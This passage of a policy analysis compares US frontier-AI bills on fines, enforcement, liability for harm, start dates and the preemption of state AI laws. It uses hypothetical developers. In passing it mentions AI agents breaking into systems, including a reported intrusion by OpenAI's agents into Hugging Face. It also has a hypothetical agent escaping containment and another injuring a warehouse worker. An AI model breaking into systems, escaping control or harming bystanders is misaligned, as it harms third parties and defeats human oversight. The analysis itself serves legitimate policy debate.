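Most violations of these proposals would involve something like a late report, a skipped audit or an unreported incident, rather than a model that threatens a catastrophe. The proposals deal with such violations mainly through fines, and a few would also make it easier for people harmed by a model to sue.

### What a violation costs

| Proposal | Violation | Penalty | Who can seek it |
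|---|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER text | Framework, audit, transparency report or incident report | Up to $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| July FRONTIER text | Most duties towards a licensed verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same |
| July FRONTIER text | Registration | $10,000 a day | The same |
| July FRONTIER text | Disobeying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if wilful | US attorney general |
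| S. 2938 | Refusing to take part in testing | At least $1 million a day | — |
| SAFE draft | Breaking its safety rules | Civil penalties, and liability to third parties | — |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing a model without approval | — | — |

A dash again means no claim either way.

Suppose Sedge opens its new model to customers on 20 June and publishes the transparency report on 18 September, 90 days late. Under the July FRONTIER text, each day counts as a separate violation, so the maximum fine is $90 million. For a company that takes in $17 billion a quarter, the fine would equal about 12 hours of revenue. For Larch, the startup, it would be three times its revenue over the past three years.

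A judge could also choose a much lower figure, and the bill includes no guidance on the amount. Congress could instead tie the fine to a developer's turnover, as the European Union's AI Act does. Under that law, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of $90 million is probably enough to make companies publish on time, since publishing costs them little, but it may not stop them from skipping safety work. Suppose Sedge's framework promises four weeks of testing, and Sedge stops after two to launch a model that earns $10 million a day. It gains $140 million. The bill doesn't make clear whether the violation is a single act on launch day or continues for as long as the model stays on sale. If it is a single act, the maximum fine is $1 million, far less than the gain. If it continues, the maximum fine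 exceeds the gain after 140 days.

S. 2938 has the opposite problem, because its fine of $1 million a day is a minimum. A judge who thought Larch had made an honest mistake would still have to fine it at least $90 million for a 90-day violation.

States set their fines per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that California allows up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. It suggests that the June draft's fines, which were also up to $1 million a day, may have been less strict, because a state might be able to punish several violations on the same day. For one late report, the June draft was probably stricter. If California counted Sedge's report as a single violation, it could collect at most $1 million.

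The heaviest penalties are for disobeying an emergency order. Even a fine of $10 million a day would be only about 5% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $17 billion a quarter, so the threat of prison for executives would probably matter more than the fine.

Under MONITOR, delaying approval could itself be a strong penalty. If the regulator held back Sedge's next model for 30 days because of an earlier violation, Sedge would lose $300 million in sales.

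### Who can take a company to court

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system set up by the July text but could not fine anyone. Only the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, can ask a court for a penalty or an injunction. The Under Secretary would therefore have to persuade the Justice Department to sue over a late report. Under the bill, state attorneys general who opt in would also receive incident reports, but there is no similar provision for the US attorney general.

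State enforcement matters because the US attorney general works for the president and might not want to sue a company the president likes. But states opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a company could argue that no state had validly opted in.

The federal government can also take over a state's case. Before suing Sedge over the late report, the attorney general of Massachusetts would normally have to notify the US attorney general and the Under Secretary. If the US attorney general then sues over the same violation, her case stops and resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to Sedge could probably protect it by suing and quickly settling for a small sum. The rule fairly spares Sedge from defending the same case in 30 courts, but a judge should have to approve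 any settlement that ends a state's case.

The July text forbids verifiers from lying in their reports, but its fines for verification failures apply only to developers. A dishonest verifier could lose its licence, and a court could order it to comply.

### Paying the people a model harms

None of these fines goes to victims. The July text gives them no right to sue a developer for breaking its rules, although they could still sue under ordinary state negligence law.

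SAFE would go further and, according to Hashim and colleagues, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In a negligence case, the warehouse worker whose arm Sedge's agent broke would have to prove that Sedge had been careless, using logs and test records that Sedge holds. Whether SAFE would remove that requirement depends on the wording of the final bill. If it does, he would only have to prove that Sedge's agent broke his arm.

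Liability has an advantage over fines because the amount owed rises with the harm. A company that expects to pay for every warehouse its agents break into has a reason to improve its containment, even if no regulation covers it. But liability works badly for the worst disasters. No developer could easily pay for the $260 billion attack in the verifier's example, and a much smaller disaster would bankrupt Larch. Once a company expects to lose everything, a disaster ten times larger costs it nothing extra. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but insurers would limit their cover.

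Others have proposed similar rules in less detail. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. OpenAI's blueprint accepts liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the part of the blueprint that would give its other duties consequences, but points out that OpenAI states it as a single principle and works out preemption in much more detail. The criticism is fair, because a court can't apply the principle until someone decides what each side must prove.

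According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Senate negotiators debated enforcing their proposed duty of care before anyone was hurt, by letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

### If Congress acted on 1 March 2027

The table shows when the main duties would begin if the July FRONTIER text or SAFE became law on 1 March 2027. It assumes that the Under Secretary meets every deadline and licenses the first verifier on 1 March 2028, about six months after the licensing rules are due.

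| Date | Proposal | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | July FRONTIER text | Duty to publish transparency reports, emergency powers and the override of state law begin |
| Soon after 1 March 2027 | SAFE | Emergency power begins |
| 28 August 2027 | July FRONTIER text | Rules on frameworks and verifiers due, and the incident channel opens |
| About 28 November 2027 | July FRONTIER text | First quarterly summaries of internal risks |
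| 1 March 2028 | July FRONTIER text | Large developers must have published frameworks, registered and hired auditors |
| 1 September 2028 | SAFE | Most duties begin |
| 1 March 2029 | July FRONTIER text | Very large developers must have hired verifiers |
| 1 September 2029 | July FRONTIER text | First verifiers' reports due |

SAFE's main duties start six months after companies publish their frameworks under the July text, but government evaluators could be at work a year before the first verifier has to report.

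The first audits would provide little information. A large developer has to hire its auditor by the same day it has to publish its framework, so the auditor might have only a few weeks of compliance to check. The first audit covering a full year would probably come in 2029. The early transparency reports have a similar weakness. They have to describe risk assessments made under the company's framework, but for the first year the bill doesn't require any company to have a framework.

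### Are the delays too long?

Two and a half years is a long time in this industry. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. By the end of July, the government had restricted access to Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the July text had become law the day Anthropic announced Mythos, the first verifier's report would have been due around October 2028, on the same assumptions.

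Some delay is unavoidable because the Under Secretary must hire staff and write the rules, and firms that want to be verifiers need to know those rules before applying.

The case for a year's delay on frameworks is much weaker. CSIS finds that the state laws and bills on frontier AI share core requirements, including a duty to implement and publish a safety framework. The largest developers therefore already have one. Congress could require them to file their existing frameworks within 30 days and revise them once the federal minimum is ready. SAFE could also start in stages, with evaluators entering the companies before the government finishes writing its safety standards, because they would learn things that the people writing the standards need to know.

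### From a three-year override to none

Before any of these proposals appeared, the Senate had already rejected a broad override of state AI laws, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Trump kept asking for an override. He called for "one Federal Standard" that November and signed an executive order on a national framework a month later, as Jung (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Jung argues that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

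The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving them free to regulate how people use and sell AI. The laws affected included the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws, though the text made no distinction between that and preempting them. CAISI's powers would also have ended after three years, so the states would have regained their authority when the federal system expired.

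Safety groups objected strongly to the override. Brad Carson, president of ARI, called it a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but concluded its sweeping override made it "net-negative as written".

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the July FRONTIER text as drawn from the broader June draft. The July text narrowed the override of state law but made it permanent. The override covers disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses use AI, their protections for children and their control over what their own agencies buy.

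Read literally, this list produces some odd results. California could forbid the release of any model that helps novices make pathogens, because that is a safety standard rather than a disclosure rule, but it could not make the developer publish its test results, hire an auditor or get a state licence. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they concern what employees report rather than what developers disclose. That matters because the July text has none of its own.

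The override also applies to more companies than the federal duties do. Under the July text, Larch doesn't have to write a safety framework, and no state could require it to. The same is true of a developer whose small but dangerous model took less than 10^26 operations to train.

The proposals after July differed on whether to override state AI laws. Stan reported that the Senate draft would have done so. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws, but after criticism the company promised to rewrite that language. SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER text would all leave stronger state laws in place.

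### A year without a framework rule

The July text has a serious timing problem because its override has no starting date. In the example, the override would therefore take effect on 1 March 2027, a year before the federal duty to publish a framework. Sedge could take its framework off its website on 2 March, when California could no longer object and the federal government could not do so until 2028.

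Incident reporting would have a shorter gap. If one of Sedge's agents escaped on 1 June 2027 without putting anyone in danger, the states could not demand a report. Federal law would require Sedge to report within 72 hours, but the required channel might not open until 28 August.

The override bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that its 2025 law is not new. Companies would reply that "new" means anything beyond the federal rules, and that a ban on enforcing state laws makes little sense unless it covers existing ones. The sponsors could avoid a lawsuit by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

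### Which duties companies would owe twice

If Congress enacted the July text's duties without its override, a large developer would have to meet several of them at both levels.

| Federal duty | States with a similar duty |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois |
| Publish transparency reports | California, New York, Illinois |
| Report critical safety incidents | California, New York, Illinois |
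| Send summaries of internal risks | California, at least |
| File ownership and business details | New York, Illinois |
| Undergo an independent audit | Illinois |

Much of this work would be the same for each recipient, so Sedge could publish a single framework that met the strictest rule on each point. Hiring four more people at $400,000 each to handle the state filings would cost $1.6 million a year, or less than 0.1% of its AI budget.

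Reporting incidents would be more awkward, because each state has its own definition and deadline. Sedge's staff would have to work through four sets of rules while trying to stop an agent, and one missed report could lead to four fines. Congress could fix much of this without overriding state law by letting companies file a single report with the Under Secretary, who would pass it on to the states.

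When a company cannot obey both a federal and a state law, the federal law prevails under the Constitution, even if Congress has said nothing about preemption. This rule makes direct contradictions less of a problem.

### The case for one national standard

Sedge sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state could in effect set the rules for the whole country. Voters in Ohio have no say in what California's legislature decides. Most states also lack both the experts and the security clearances to deal with the national security questions that frontier models raise.

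Supporters worry more about future laws than about the three existing ones, which are fairly similar. The sponsors of H.R. 9925 say in a summary quoted by Ripon Advance that uniform rules would avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". If 20 more states passed laws and five of them required different tests before release, Sedge might spend months on tests that added little to its model's safety. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that development suits a uniform federal system, while states have traditionally handled the harm AI products cause consumers.

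But the think tank also doubts that anyone can separate the two cleanly, because developers keep changing their models after release. Suppose a state bans chatbots from giving teenagers advice on self-harm, and Sedge can comply only by retraining its model. Under the June draft, Sedge could have argued that the state was regulating development. The July text handles this case much better because it expressly protects state laws on children's safety.

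### The case for a federal minimum

Under a federal minimum, Congress sets rules that apply nationwide and states may add stricter ones. ARI and its allies asked the Senate for such a minimum in September, warning against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal standards. Carson objected that the June draft would turn the current minimum for state legislation into a federal maximum.

The past two years support them. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI while Congress passed none. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law. A state legislature can often fix a bad definition within a year. If Congress permanently overrode state laws and left "loss of control" undefined, only Congress could correct the mistake.

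States are also a safeguard against a federal government that doesn't enforce its own law. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who writes the rules. A president who opposed regulation could therefore choose an attorney general who would never sue and a Commerce Secretary who would appoint someone to write weak rules. States that had opted in could still enforce the federal rules, but they could not replace them with better ones.

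The case for overriding state law gets stronger as the federal law does. Trading California's disclosure rules for SAFE's evaluators and binding standards might be good for safety. The July text would be a worse trade, because it copies much of what the states already require and would leave a year's gap in the meantime.

An override of state law is also the main thing Congress can offer the industry and the White House in return for accepting regulation. The latest bills don't include one, which makes Trump's signature harder to get. A reasonable compromise might be a narrower override that applies only to companies with a matching federal duty, begins only when that duty does, and expires after five years unless Congress renews it.
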